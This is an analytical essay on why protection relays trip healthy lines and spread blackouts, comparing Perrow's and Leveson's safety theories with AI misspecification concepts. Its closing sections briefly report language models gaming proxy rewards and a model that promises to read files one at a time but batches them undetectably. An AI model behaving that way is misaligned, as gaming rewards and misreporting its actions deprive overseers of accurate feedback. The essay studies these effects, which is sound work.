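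Time is the main limit on the high reliability reply when it is applied to protection. Operators can plan rolling blackouts over minutes or hours, but they cannot negotiate with another company during a zone 3 delay. Their skill can prevent a cascade only by keeping voltages and flows away from the relays' limits beforehand. In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had until 16:05:57 to do this, but they lacked the information they needed.

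### A comparison of three US grids

In 2012, Allan Mazur and Todd Metcalfe tried to test Perrow's theory by comparing reliability data from three US power grids of different sizes. They reasoned that if the theory were right, a larger grid's greater risk of catastrophic failure should outweigh the benefits of connecting more power stations and customers. Brown reports that they found no relationship between size and reliability, and concluded that the theory does not accurately predict how power grids perform.

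Their data covered only 2007 to 2010, which leaves out the 2003 blackout. Brown objects that three years of data cannot settle a question about accidents that occur decades apart. If each of the three grids has a catastrophic cascade once in 30 years on average, the chance of seeing none in any of them over three years is about 74 percent. If the largest grid is twice as prone to cascades as the others, the chance is still 67 percent. Three years without a catastrophic cascade would therefore be likely in either case. Perrow similarly wrote that it would take two or three decades to estimate deregulation's effect on reliability. Brown gives more weight to a study of 22 years of outage records, whose distribution of blackout sizes fits the theory better.

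Size is also a problematic measure because Perrow says a complex system need not have many components, and he counts universities as complex. A large grid with few long-reaching relays could be less complex, in his sense, than a small grid with many. Perrow notes that researchers have measured complexity and coupling directly in the petroleum industry and found support for the theory. A comparable study of grids would need to count the relays that respond to conditions on other lines and measure how quickly they act.

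## Leveson's view: safe parts under inadequate control

Perrow's theory explains accidents as combinations of failures, which makes it hard to apply to relays that trip exactly as set. Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), does not assume that something must fail. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she argues that accidents happen when a system's controls do not keep its parts, and the interactions between them, within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks or because working parts interact badly.

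### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. An engineer can estimate it by testing the component alone, but safety depends on how the component's behaviour affects the rest of the system. In Leveson's example of a valve in an industrial plant, tests can show that the valve is reliable, but nobody can call it safe without knowing how the plant uses it.

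Leveson illustrates this with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. If a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer was supposed to sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. It received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor. The computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so it kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air, even though every component, including the software, had met its specification.

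Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for engineers, describe a case that resembles the shared limit on German solar inverters. A car rental company in Washington state had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as cars do on a ferry. The device disabled all the rental cars on board, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks had removed them.

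The relay on the Sammis-Star line was reliable by this definition in August 2003, but that did not make the grid safer. If the relay had been broken, the line would probably have stayed in service longer.

Records of misoperations also suggest that better hardware would solve only part of the problem. NERC's *BES Protection System Misoperation Reduction Workshop* (2024) lists 1,378 misoperations from incorrect settings between 2019 and 2023, and 1,032 from relay failures and malfunctions. But an incorrect setting usually differs from what the owner intended. Leveson's claim also covers settings that match the owner's intention and still endanger the grid.

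### Constraints, controllers and feedback

Leveson's accident model is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic concept is the safety constraint, a condition the system must satisfy to stay safe. In the reactor, water had to be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst was flowing. The software therefore always had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, but nobody had written that requirement.

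Controllers enforce the constraints. A controller can be a person, a device or an organization, and it needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. The model describes the current state of the process and how it can change. A thermostat's model may have only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a very large model. Accidents often happen when the model doesn't match the process.

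Controllers form a hierarchy. Each level sets constraints for the level below and needs feedback on whether they work. Leveson points out that setting constraints and getting feedback both take time, and that new standards can take years. Organizations often handle these delays by delegating decisions to a lower level, which gets information sooner. Relay settings are an extreme example, because an engineer chooses them years ahead and a device acts on them in a fraction of a second.

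The causes of the 2003 blackout fit this model well. Lecture slides from Texas A&M University list the four that the official report gave. FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own system, especially the risk of voltage instability, so its process model was wrong. It was poorly aware of what was happening that day, which is a lack of feedback. It did not enforce the constraint that trees must stay clear of lines. The region's reliability organizations also failed, so there was no effective control from above.

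STAMP also doesn't require investigators to decide where the causes of an accident begin. Leveson argues that the choice of first event in any chain is arbitrary, since investigators could always go further back, and that they often stop when they find someone to blame. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali in Colombia after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the step from the pilot's intention to the wrong entry, including the crew's haste, the airline's training and the lack of an international standard for such databases. Each fully explains the step, but preventing another crash requires considering all of them. An investigation of the Sammis-Star trip would similarly cover the overload, the relay's reach, the review of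 its settings and the rules of the time.

### An analysis of one zone 3 relay

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to apply this model before an accident. They name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and look for their causes. They use a related method, CAST, to examine accidents that have already happened.

For example, the hypothetical 345-kilovolt line from the account of 2003 has a zone 3 circle that reaches 110 ohms along the line's own angle and 63 ohms in the direction of a load at 30 degrees.

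**Losses and hazards.** The main loss to prevent is that customers lose their supply. Damage to equipment is another. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, and that designers or operators can do something about. Lightning is therefore not a hazard in this sense. Two hazards matter for the relay:

- H1: a short circuit stays connected to the grid.
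- H2: the grid has too little transmission capacity left to supply its customers without overloading the remaining lines.

This list leaves out "the relay trips on load" because the handbook keeps individual components out of the hazards. Naming a component too early can lead analysts to overlook other causes. Reversing a hazard gives a system constraint. For H2, the constraint is that the grid must keep enough capacity to supply its customers without overloading its lines.

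**Control structure.** In the United States, the chain of control from the regulator to the relay looks roughly like this.

| Controller | What it does to the level below | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | approves mandatory standards | NERC's reports and inquiries into large disturbances |
| NERC and its regional bodies | write and enforce standards | owners' reports on relay operations and misoperations |
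| The line's owner | chooses and enters the settings | relay logs and studies of the grid |
| The relay | signals the breaker to open | voltage and current at one end of the line |

Grid operators are outside this chain. They can reduce the load on the line or open it themselves, but they do not choose the relay's reach. Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers act on the same process without communicating, each may rely on wrong assumptions about the other. For example, operators who plan to relieve an overload within ten minutes are assuming that no relay will trip the line first.

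**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the trip signal.

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | a breaker sticks during a fault on the next line, and the zone 3 relay does not trip | H1 |
| Given when harmful | the relay trips a healthy, heavily loaded line after the grid has lost several others | H2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | the relay trips before the relay nearer the fault has had time to clear it | H2 |
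| Stopped too soon or applied too long | the trip signal ends before the breaker has opened | H1 |

The last type applies only to actions that have a duration, such as the trip signal, which has to last until the breaker has operated. If the signal lasts too long and stays on after the fault has gone, operators may be unable to put the line back into service, which leads to H2.

Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete". Their claim covers the ways an action can be wrong, but not the circumstances that make it wrong. Analysts still have to think of those circumstances, which in the second row are heavy load and low voltage on a grid that has already lost several lines.

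A controller may give an unsafe command because it has broken down, its decision rule is flawed, its process model is wrong, or another controller gave it an unsafe instruction. If the example line carries 1,500 MVA at 85 percent of normal voltage and a load angle of 30 degrees, the relay measures 57 ohms, which is inside the 63-ohm limit, and trips when the delay runs out.

The relay is working, and its measurements are correct. Its process model has one variable with two values, fault and no fault, and any reading inside the circle sets the variable to "fault". Low impedance usually means a fault, but here it is caused by heavy load at low voltage. The handbook describes a similar error in an aircraft's automatic brakes. The measured wheel speed can briefly fall to zero while the anti-skid function is active. If the brake controller's process model then shows the aircraft as stopped, the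 controller does not brake even though the aircraft is still rolling.

The relay also lacks the feedback about the rest of the grid that it would need to avoid H2. A better process model could therefore let the relay distinguish load from faults, but not lines the grid can spare from lines it needs.

The same questions apply one level up, because the engineer who sets the relay is also a controller, whose process model is a study of the grid. The study may have been accurate when the engineer chose the relay's reach but become wrong as power flows grew. Leveson stresses that safety margins tend to shrink this way, through many small changes that each seem reasonable. Owners can counter this by reviewing old settings. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Protection System Workshop Presentations August 2024* (2024) describes such a review by the utility AEP, which revised the settings of 112 relays on its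 765-kilovolt lines. AEP expected this to greatly reduce misoperations from outdated and incorrect settings.

### The constraint, and who could enforce it

Reversing the second unsafe control action gives a constraint on the relay:

*The zone 3 relay must not trip a healthy line while the grid needs that line's capacity.*

The relay cannot satisfy the constraint as written, because it measures neither condition directly. An engineer has to restate it in terms of voltage and current. NERC's 150 percent rule does this, so the analysis reaches much the same conclusion as protection engineers did after the blackout.

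In STPA, the analyst also compares each constraint directly with the others. Reversing the first unsafe control action requires the relay to trip for a distant fault when a breaker sticks, which may need a longer reach than NERC's rule allows. If the relay cannot satisfy both constraints, the owner can assign the backup task to protection at the next substation.

A line's owner can enforce the constraint on its own relays, but enforcing it across a grid takes an organization with authority over many owners. In Leveson's terms, the constraint existed in 2003 but nobody enforced it, because no organization had that authority and NERC's guide on zone 3 settings was vague and voluntary.

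NERC now has legal authority to enforce its standards. NERC's *2023 Misops Workshop Presentations* (2023) describe a mandatory collection of data on relay operations and misoperations. NERC uses the data to study industry trends and keeps it separate from compliance checks. STAMP requires this kind of feedback, though the data can miss harmful trips that owners judge correct.

In Spain in 2025, control was divided among more parties. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) summarizes the expert panel's findings as several interacting factors, including ineffective voltage control, misaligned protection settings, manual switching of reactors and limited observability. Most of these are flaws in constraints, commands or feedback, and no single company could have corrected them all.

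### The argument with Perrow

Leveson and three colleagues criticized Perrow in the journal *Organization Studies* in 2009. In a later version of the argument, Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but reject Perrow's conclusion that such accidents are inevitable. They think he reaches it because he considers only one engineering solution, redundancy.

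They agree with him that redundancy can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also make systems safer by replacing hazardous materials, removing unnecessary complexity, separating parts that do not need to interact, and installing interlocks that prevent dangerous sequences. Many of these measures make a system simpler. Dulac and colleagues argue that simpler, less coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though with some loss of efficiency or function. How much to give up for safety is partly a moral and political question.

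They also argue that engineers don't have to foresee every accident. A ship needs lifeboats whatever makes it sink. Automatic load shedding is a similar safeguard on a power grid, since it responds to a shortage of generation from any cause. In the Iberian blackout, however, load shedding raised the voltage and disconnected more generators, so designers of a general safeguard still have to check what else it affects.

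The criticism is somewhat unfair to Perrow, who acknowledged that air traffic control had become both simpler and less tightly coupled. The two sides differ mainly on how often such redesign is possible. Two changes to protection support Leveson's side. Replacing a long zone 3 reach with backup at the next substation removes a hidden connection between distant lines, and Germany's gradual frequency response removed a shared limit without adding any backup.

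Dulac and colleagues are less convincing on grids as a whole. They claim that the systems in the high reliability studies, which included utility grid management, were neither complex nor tightly coupled. They defend this in detail for air traffic control and aircraft carriers, but not for grids. The claim may be true of the hours in which operators schedule power stations, but it is hard to reconcile with the three 345-kilovolt lines that tripped in Michigan within 0.6 seconds.

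### What studies of power equipment have found

Researchers have applied STPA to several kinds of power equipment. The closest study to the zone 3 example is *Modelagem e avaliação de subestação digital conforme padrão IEC 61850* (Cabral, 2024), a Brazilian dissertation on an industrial substation whose relays exchange digital messages. Cabral used STPA to model the relays, their commands and possible loss scenarios, and used the results to choose laboratory tests. The tests compared the existing protection with a new scheme during overloads and short circuits, with and without a breaker that failed to open. Another test combined a short circuit with a failure of the communication network. Cabral concluded that STPA is valuable for modeling the interactions between layers of control, and that the new scheme made the substation safer and more autonomous.

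Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification*, examined voltage control on a local network with solar panels. One of its control loops adjusts how much reactive power the solar inverters produce or absorb. They found that a late instruction can make the voltage oscillate, and that slow communication equipment or an attacker jamming a wireless link could cause the delay. They also found that failing to make inverters absorb reactive power could lead to overvoltage. Something similar happened on a much larger scale in Spain, where renewable plants did not absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose.

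Smith and colleagues designed an experiment to determine how serious the oscillations would be. It varies the length of the delay, its location and the number of buildings involved. Using an experiment for this is sensible, because STPA can identify a dangerous interaction but cannot calculate its size.

Other studies concern equipment connected to the grid. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) used CAST to analyze the unintended start of an emergency diesel generator at a partner's plant and found that it gave insight into how information moved between the plant's equipment and staff. For grid batteries, *Large-scale energy storage system* lists a missing smoke alert among the unsafe control actions, because gas from damaged cells could build up to a flammable mixture before operators knew. A 2021 report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes that the nuclear industry has evaluated and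 applied STPA since about 2011 and suggests that the agency could use it to simplify its guidance on digital controls.

These studies show that engineers can apply STPA to power equipment and derive specific requirements. None of them compares grids that used STPA with grids that did not, so they do not show whether it prevents blackouts.

### No probabilities

STPA deliberately considers the worst case, so it does not estimate how likely a scenario is. This is a drawback when two constraints conflict. On the example line, a reach of 110 ohms gives better backup and a reach of 78 ohms tolerates more load. STPA can identify the danger in each setting but not which danger is greater. To choose, the owner needs to know roughly how often breakers stick, how often the line runs near its limit, and how much harm each mistake would do.

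Some engineers therefore want to combine the two approaches. *Energy Storage for Large Scale/Utility Renewable Energy System* finds STPA suitable for complicated storage systems but argues for adding a probability assessment. In *FERC Risk-Informed Decision Making Applied to Digital Protection Systems* (2023), Erwin, Torres and colleagues use a risk-based method to compare design choices for protection systems. Erwin and Torres work for the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and one of their co-authors works for a relay manufacturer.

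Leveson replies that probabilities can mislead when the danger comes from a design. A worn part fails at random, but a relay with a 63-ohm limit will trip every time the reading stays at 57 ohms for the full delay. Leveson and Thomas also cite an airliner's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. In *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, a thesis Leveson supervised, Gregorian and Yoo (2023) similarly criticize traditional risk assessment for concentrating on component failures and overlooking the hazards that exist before anything fails.

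Probability calculations are especially inaccurate when they treat related events as independent. Suppose each of 14 relays has a 1 percent chance of tripping wrongly on a day when the grid is under stress. If the trips were independent, the chance of all 14 tripping wrongly would be 0.01^14, or one in 10^28. In August 2003, 14 important lines tripped on zone 3 or similar elements within five minutes, because each loss moved the readings on other lines towards their limits.

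This is a good argument against careless calculation, but not against all use of probability. A careful analyst would model how one trip affects the next. Grid owners can also measure how a line's load and voltage vary, and estimate how often they come near the relay's limit. STPA is useful earlier, when analysts are deciding what to count. *Analyzing system safety in lithium-ion grid energy storage* (Rosewater and Williams, 2015) concludes that STPA may also be more cost effective than probabilistic assessment for such batteries.

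### Easier in hindsight

The zone 3 analysis above started from heavy load at low voltage because the 2003 blackout had already shown that this combination matters. An analyst without that knowledge would have had to search for it. Suppose six yes-or-no conditions describe the relay's situation: a fault on its own line, a fault beyond it, a stuck breaker, low voltage, heavy load, and a neighbouring line out of service. They form 64 combinations, and checking each for the four types of unsafe action gives 256 cases. That is manageable for one relay, but the analyst will find the danger only if low voltage and heavy load are on the list.

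For load shedding in Spain, the analyst would have needed to consider high voltage, even though the relay measures only frequency. STPA encourages this because the analyst starts from the state of the whole system and looks for conditions in which a command would be harmful, but it does not guarantee that anyone will think of high voltage.

Leveson and Thomas report evidence that STPA works without hindsight. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. They also write that STPA found every scenario older methods found, and more. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) gives a plausible reason: STPA is similar to fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures behind it, but STPA also includes scenarios in which nothing fails. Still,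 Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and they give no figures for these comparisons.

Hindsight matters less for zone 3 than it first appears, because engineers knew before 2003 that such relays could trip on load. But there was no firm limit and no one to enforce one. This supports STAMP as an account of how the danger persisted more than it supports STPA as a way to discover it.

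No blackout could count as evidence against Leveson's theory, because she defines accidents as the result of inadequate control. If an ice storm brings down a line, an analyst can always argue that the design did not require a strong enough line. The useful test is whether analysts who use STPA find dangerous conditions earlier, or find ones that others miss.

### Nobody in charge of the whole grid

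STAMP works most naturally where someone has authority over the whole system, as an aircraft manufacturer has over a design. Power grids have many owners. Stefferud (2025) notes in *Systems Engineering Approaches to Address Cybersecurity Challenges of the Electric Grid* that customers own many of the solar installations. There may be no controller able to enforce a constraint on the combined behaviour of all this equipment.

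Leveson and Thomas partly answer this. They do not assume in their control diagrams that anyone obeys, and drawing a diagram can reveal a controller that lacks the feedback it needs, or an organization that receives a warning but has no power to act on it. A diagram for data centres would have shown before July 2024 that no reliability standard governed how their backup systems disconnected from the grid. The analysis can identify missing authority, which legislators or regulators can then address. The German government addressed such a gap when it ordered the retrofit of existing solar inverters.

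This can take a long time. Spain's proposal to bring renewable plants into active voltage control was still awaiting approval when the blackout happened. Until such a rule takes effect, operators can only work around the settings that other companies have chosen, and they need to know those settings to do so. To help, Albustami and Taha propose a voltage security assessment that takes protection settings into account.

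## The view that a relay setting is a misspecified objective

Leveson's method traces a harmful trip to a flawed process model or to a constraint that nobody enforced. Another explanation is that the setting does not fully capture what the engineer who chose it wanted, which was for the relay to disconnect faults and otherwise leave the line in service. A relay cannot directly measure whether there is a fault, so the engineer gave it a rule about voltage, current and time. The relay can follow this rule exactly and still do something the engineer did not want. AI researchers call such an objective misspecified.

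A relay compares a number with a limit and has no goal of its own. The engineer has the objective, and the setting is an attempt to write it down. A relaying textbook on GE Vernova's website describes the purpose of protection as minimizing both damage to equipment and interruptions to service, but neither aim appears in a relay's setting.

### What power engineers have argued

Some power engineers have come close to this view. Hines, Jia and Talukdar (2004), in *Distributed Model Predictive Control for Electric Grids*, argue that cascades happen because automatic controls cannot make good trade-offs between protecting equipment and keeping it in service. These aims conflict during an overload. If the overload lasts long enough to endanger a line, protection disconnects the line, which may overload others.

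They also warn that devices with incomplete information can make decisions that are correct locally but wrong for the grid. They meant the software controllers they proposed, but the warning applies equally to relays. *Reciprocally altruistic agents for the mitigation of cascading failures in power grids* (Hines and Talukdar, 2009) applies the point to distance relays, which reduce local risk by interrupting fault current but can increase the risk to the whole grid by spreading a cascade. *Cyber-Physical Vulnerability Analysis* (Hasan, Chhokra and colleagues, 2017) similarly notes that local information lets relays act quickly, but that locally optimal solutions may not make the whole system more stable.

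Brown's article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine mentions researchers who would set relays based on the cost of an outage to the system, not only the cost of the protected component. Relays set this way might leave some lines overloaded but prevent a cascade.

These engineers were writing about grid control, not AI. Comparing a relay's setting with an AI system's objective is an interpretation that goes beyond their argument.

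### The setting as the answer to a problem

Let m be the relay's measurement, θ its limit and T its delay. The relay trips if:

m < θ throughout the time T

For a distance relay, m is the apparent impedance and θ is the edge of the trip region in the direction of the reading. For a relay that trips on high current or voltage, the inequality is reversed.

The engineer chooses θ by considering a set of design cases, such as a short circuit at the far end of the next line or the heaviest expected load. In effect, the engineer tries to minimize:

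C(θ) = sum over design cases d of p(d) × c(d, θ)

Here p(d) is how often case d occurs, and c(d, θ) is the cost of what a relay with limit θ would do in that case. Engineers often follow written criteria instead of calculating this sum, but the criteria serve the same purpose.

Designers and operators care about a different sum:

C*(θ) = sum over all real situations s of P(s) × c*(s, θ)

This sum includes situations that nobody studied, and c* counts the costs to everyone. A setting is misspecified if it does well on C but badly on C*. C and C* can differ for three reasons.

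One problem is that a relay's measurement reliably indicates a fault only in ordinary conditions. Examples include load encroachment and the British islanding protection that responded in August 2019 to changes in the main grid's own frequency.

The design cases may also leave out conditions in which the grid is under stress. Germany's 50.2-hertz rule, for example, suited a grid with little solar power but stayed in force as solar capacity grew. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Implementation of the Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme* (2011), argues that the balance between dependability and security should change with the condition of the grid, whereas a fixed setting θ keeps the balance that suited the design cases.

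Finally, the cost may leave out effects on other equipment. An engineer may count the damage a missed fault would do to a line and the inconvenience of losing the line, but not the load that would then shift onto other lines. According to Barnes and colleagues, a bias towards dependability leads to most hidden failures. That bias usually makes sense for a line's owner.

Correcting only one of these errors may not change the engineer's choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 110-ohm reach on the hypothetical 345-kilovolt line clears one fault every 20 years that a 78-ohm reach would miss, and that this fault, if missed, would destroy a $10 million transformer. The longer reach also trips the line on load once every 50 years, and each trip costs the owner $100,000. One in 50 of those trips spreads a blackout that costs society $6 billion. The table gives the expected cost per year.

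| What the engineer counts | Reach of 110 ohms | Reach of 78 ohms |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary conditions, owner's costs | $0 | $500,000 |
| the stressed grid as well, owner's costs | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| the stressed grid as well, everyone's costs | $2.4 million | $500,000 |

Adding the stressed grid to the study makes almost no difference if the engineer counts only the owner's losses. The shorter reach becomes the better choice only when the engineer includes the cost of the blackout. Even then, the longer reach is cheaper for society too if fewer than about one in 240 of these trips spread a blackout, and nobody knows that probability well. A missed fault can also disturb the wider grid, which would further favour the longer reach.

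### Three lines and 270 megawatts

An overload relay's setting doesn't account for the harm that tripping a line can do to the rest of the system. Suppose three parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, carry 90 megawatts each to a city that has no other supply. If one line is lost, the other two carry 135 megawatts each. Their overload relays measure this correctly and trip both lines as set, which blacks out the city.

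| | Load on each remaining line | Supply to the city |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 90 MW | 270 MW |
| After one line is lost | 135 MW | 270 MW |
| If both relays trip | none | 0 MW |
| If operators or automatic controls shed 70 MW first | 100 MW | 200 MW |

Each relay protected its own line from overload, but together they cut off the whole city. Shedding 70 megawatts would have protected both lines equally well and kept about three-quarters of the supply. The relays could not do this, because they can only open breakers on their own lines.

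According to Hines and Talukdar, separate decisions like these produce the best result for everyone when no controller's best decision affects the decisions of the others. The three lines violate this condition because, if one of the two remaining relays trips first, the load on the last line jumps from 135 to 270 megawatts.

The example starts with more power on the lines than operators would normally allow. They usually leave enough spare capacity to lose any single line, which here would limit the total to 200 megawatts. The lines around Cleveland and Akron were in a similar state by the late afternoon of 14 August 2003. Load shedding also has to be fast. Hines and colleagues estimate that controls would have to remove an overload within one to two seconds to prevent a trip by a zone 3 relay or a time-delayed overcurrent relay.

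Simulations suggest the difference in outcome can be much larger on a real network. Hines and Talukdar removed seven branches from a standard 300-node model grid. If the resulting overloads persisted, the model cascaded to a near-total blackout. A controller with information about the whole grid prevented this by shedding 100 megawatts, or 0.43 percent of demand, and adjusting generators. When it could not adjust the generators' voltages, it had to shed 164 megawatts.

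The overload relays in the three-line example are meant to detect overloads, so their measurement was good and only their objective was incomplete. In the Sammis-Star trip, the measurement was also flawed. Hines and colleagues' account of conflicting aims therefore fits the three-line example better than the Sammis-Star trip.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

AI researchers have several ways to describe the gap between what designers want and what they write down. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini distinguished three specifications of a system in a 2018 post on the blog of DeepMind's safety researchers. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug in reasonable time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer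 builds in, such as a formula that penalizes slowness and coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

The same terms apply to the Granada transformer that tripped in Spain in April 2025. Ideally, its protection would have prevented damage and kept the solar and wind plants connected while the grid's voltage was within the permitted range. It was designed to disconnect the plants if the voltage on their side of the transformer exceeded a limit. In practice, it disconnected them while the grid's voltage was well within the permitted range.

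These terms separate two kinds of relay problem. If a timer contact sticks shut, the relay's behaviour departs from its design. If a relay operates as set and harms the grid, its behaviour matches the design, but the design departs from the ideal. Only hardware and software connect a relay's setting to its behaviour, and engineers can test both. The two problems are harder to tell apart in a trained AI system, because a learning process comes between the objective and the behaviour. *RDA* (2026) includes this process when it defines reward design as choosing a reward function so that the behaviour learned from it satisfies an instruction.

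### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can destroy the proxy's relationship with the goal. The paper does not discuss relays, so the examples in the last column are analogies.

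| Form | What goes wrong | Possible example in protection |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors | measurement errors make some faults beyond a line look as if they are on it |
| Extremal | the proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds | heavy load at low voltage gives an impedance as low as a distant fault's |
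| Causal | acting on the proxy changes its relationship with the goal | a trip shifts load to other lines, where a low impedance may then no longer mean a fault |
| Adversarial | someone with different goals exploits the proxy | no clear case in the blackouts since 2003 |

Engineers already allow for the regressional form when they stop zone 1 at 80 to 90 percent of the line.

The extremal form seems to describe zone 3 best, but the match is incomplete. A relay's rule is much like the one in Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, in which a regulator accepts only states where a metric passes a threshold. But they define a Goodhart effect as one that optimization causes, and a relay does not search for states with low impedance. In 2003, line outages and falling voltage moved the impedance readings towards the trip region, and would have done so whatever the relays' limits were, at least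 until the first zone 3 trip.

The causal form fits better after that trip. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. Engineers set zone 3 relays using studies in which a low reading usually meant a fault. Once the relays began to trip lines, those trips caused low readings on healthy lines.

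### Settings as evidence of intent

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI system should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as a complete definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only those kinds of ground, and her reward function doesn't account for lava. A robot that follows the reward function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

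Alice's reward would have worked equally well on her test maps whether she wanted the robot to avoid lava or did not care. So the robot should consider both possible. If it also plans cautiously, it goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward the better the resulting behaviour serves the true goal in the design cases:

P(stated reward | true goal) is proportional to exp(β × value of the behaviour under the true goal)

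The number β describes how good the designer is at choosing rewards. A high β means the designer rarely chooses a poor one.

The same reasoning applies to a zone 3 setting. Suppose the engineer wanted the relay either to trip only for faults, or to open dangerously overloaded lines as well. They could have entered a plain circle or a circle with the load area cut out. Each setting scores one point for every design case it handles as the engineer wanted.

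If the design cases contain only solid short circuits and ordinary load, both settings handle every case correctly under either intention. The engineer then chooses the plain circle with probability one half under either intention, so the choice is no evidence of what the engineer wanted the relay to do during an overload.

Now add a case with an emergency load that falls inside the plain circle. If the engineer wanted overload trips, the plain circle scores one point more than the other setting. With β = 1, the probability of choosing it is:

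e / (e + 1) = 0.73

If the engineer wanted the relay to trip only for faults, the probability that they would choose the plain circle is 0.27. The plain circle is now evidence, by about 2.7 to 1, that the engineer wanted overload trips.

The engineers at Sammis chose a long reach to cover a distant fault. If they studied only that case, the setting is no evidence that they wanted the relay to open an overloaded line. If they also checked the emergency load and left the reach unchanged, they probably accepted that the relay would trip under that load. To tell which happened, reviewers would need to know which cases the engineers studied.

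The robot's cautious planning is harder to copy in a relay. Going around the lava takes the robot only a little longer, but a relay has no safe equivalent. If it waits because a reading is ambiguous, a real fault may stay connected and destroy a transformer. It could send operators an alarm instead of tripping, but that is safe only if the reading comes from load or other protection will clear the fault.

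*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a later method, which lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and combines them into one that should also work in other environments. The relays at Bredkær in Denmark only switched between their two groups of settings instead of combining them, so the sound group did not correct the faulty one.

### How recent AI research uses these ideas

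Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns large language models, but some of its definitions also apply to relays. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a reward is misspecified if it fails to rank outcomes in the order the designers would. In the three-line example, suppose the two remaining lines could carry 135 megawatts for five minutes without damage while operators shed load. Designers would prefer this to a blackout. Under the relays' rule, the overload is a violation and the blackout is acceptable, which reverses the designers' order.

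*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy and does not depend on the optimizer's intent, which makes the idea easier to apply to relays, since they have none. But according to the same summary, the gap widens as optimization pressure grows, and relays are not under the kind of pressure that trained models are. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), for example, a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero.

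*The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a problem closer to load encroachment. A language model may promise to read files one at a time and then read them all in a batch. Nine human raters who saw only the text could not reliably tell whether the model had kept its promise. The promise is worded the same either way, so a reward based on the text alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A plain circular relay similarly cannot always distinguish faults from heavy load, but it does measure the angle that could separate many of them.

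*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extends the idea to written rules. It argues that Goodhart's law appears wherever people codify rules, and that models trained under regulations can learn to exploit gaps in them. Spain's voltage rules had such a gap, since an owner could set a plant to disconnect at the grid's highest permitted operating voltage and still comply. An owner could have reason to choose such a low limit without looking for a loophole, because it also protects the plant's equipment.

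Two recent papers also suggest why relay settings may be better or worse than AI objectives. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward is unknown to the system, and the proxy carries no information about the environment beyond what the true reward provides. Relay engineers have an advantage because they study a model of the grid before choosing a setting, which should work well as long as the model is accurate. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the danger comes from closing a specification, meaning that designers stop revising it, rather than from writing one. Many relay settings stay closed for years. The paper acknowledges the objection that "open specification" may be only a placeholder for a solution.

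AI developers can also ask a model to consider the purpose of a rule. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the preamble to its rules for model behaviour should help resolve ambiguity in how to apply them. A conventional relay cannot consider the purpose of its setting, so its engineer has to put everything it should take into account into the measurement, the logic or the limit.

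### Whether the new name adds anything

The best argument against the term is that engineers already had the idea. *AI and safety* (Alexander, 2018), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that the gap between ideal and revealed specifications also occurs outside machine learning, and even outside software. Systems engineers have long distinguished between verification, which checks a product against its specification, and validation, which checks the specification against what people need. A protection engineer can call the reach at Sammis a wrong setting, and Leveson can call the rule behind it a flawed requirement. The word "objective" may also mislead people into thinking a relay pursues something.

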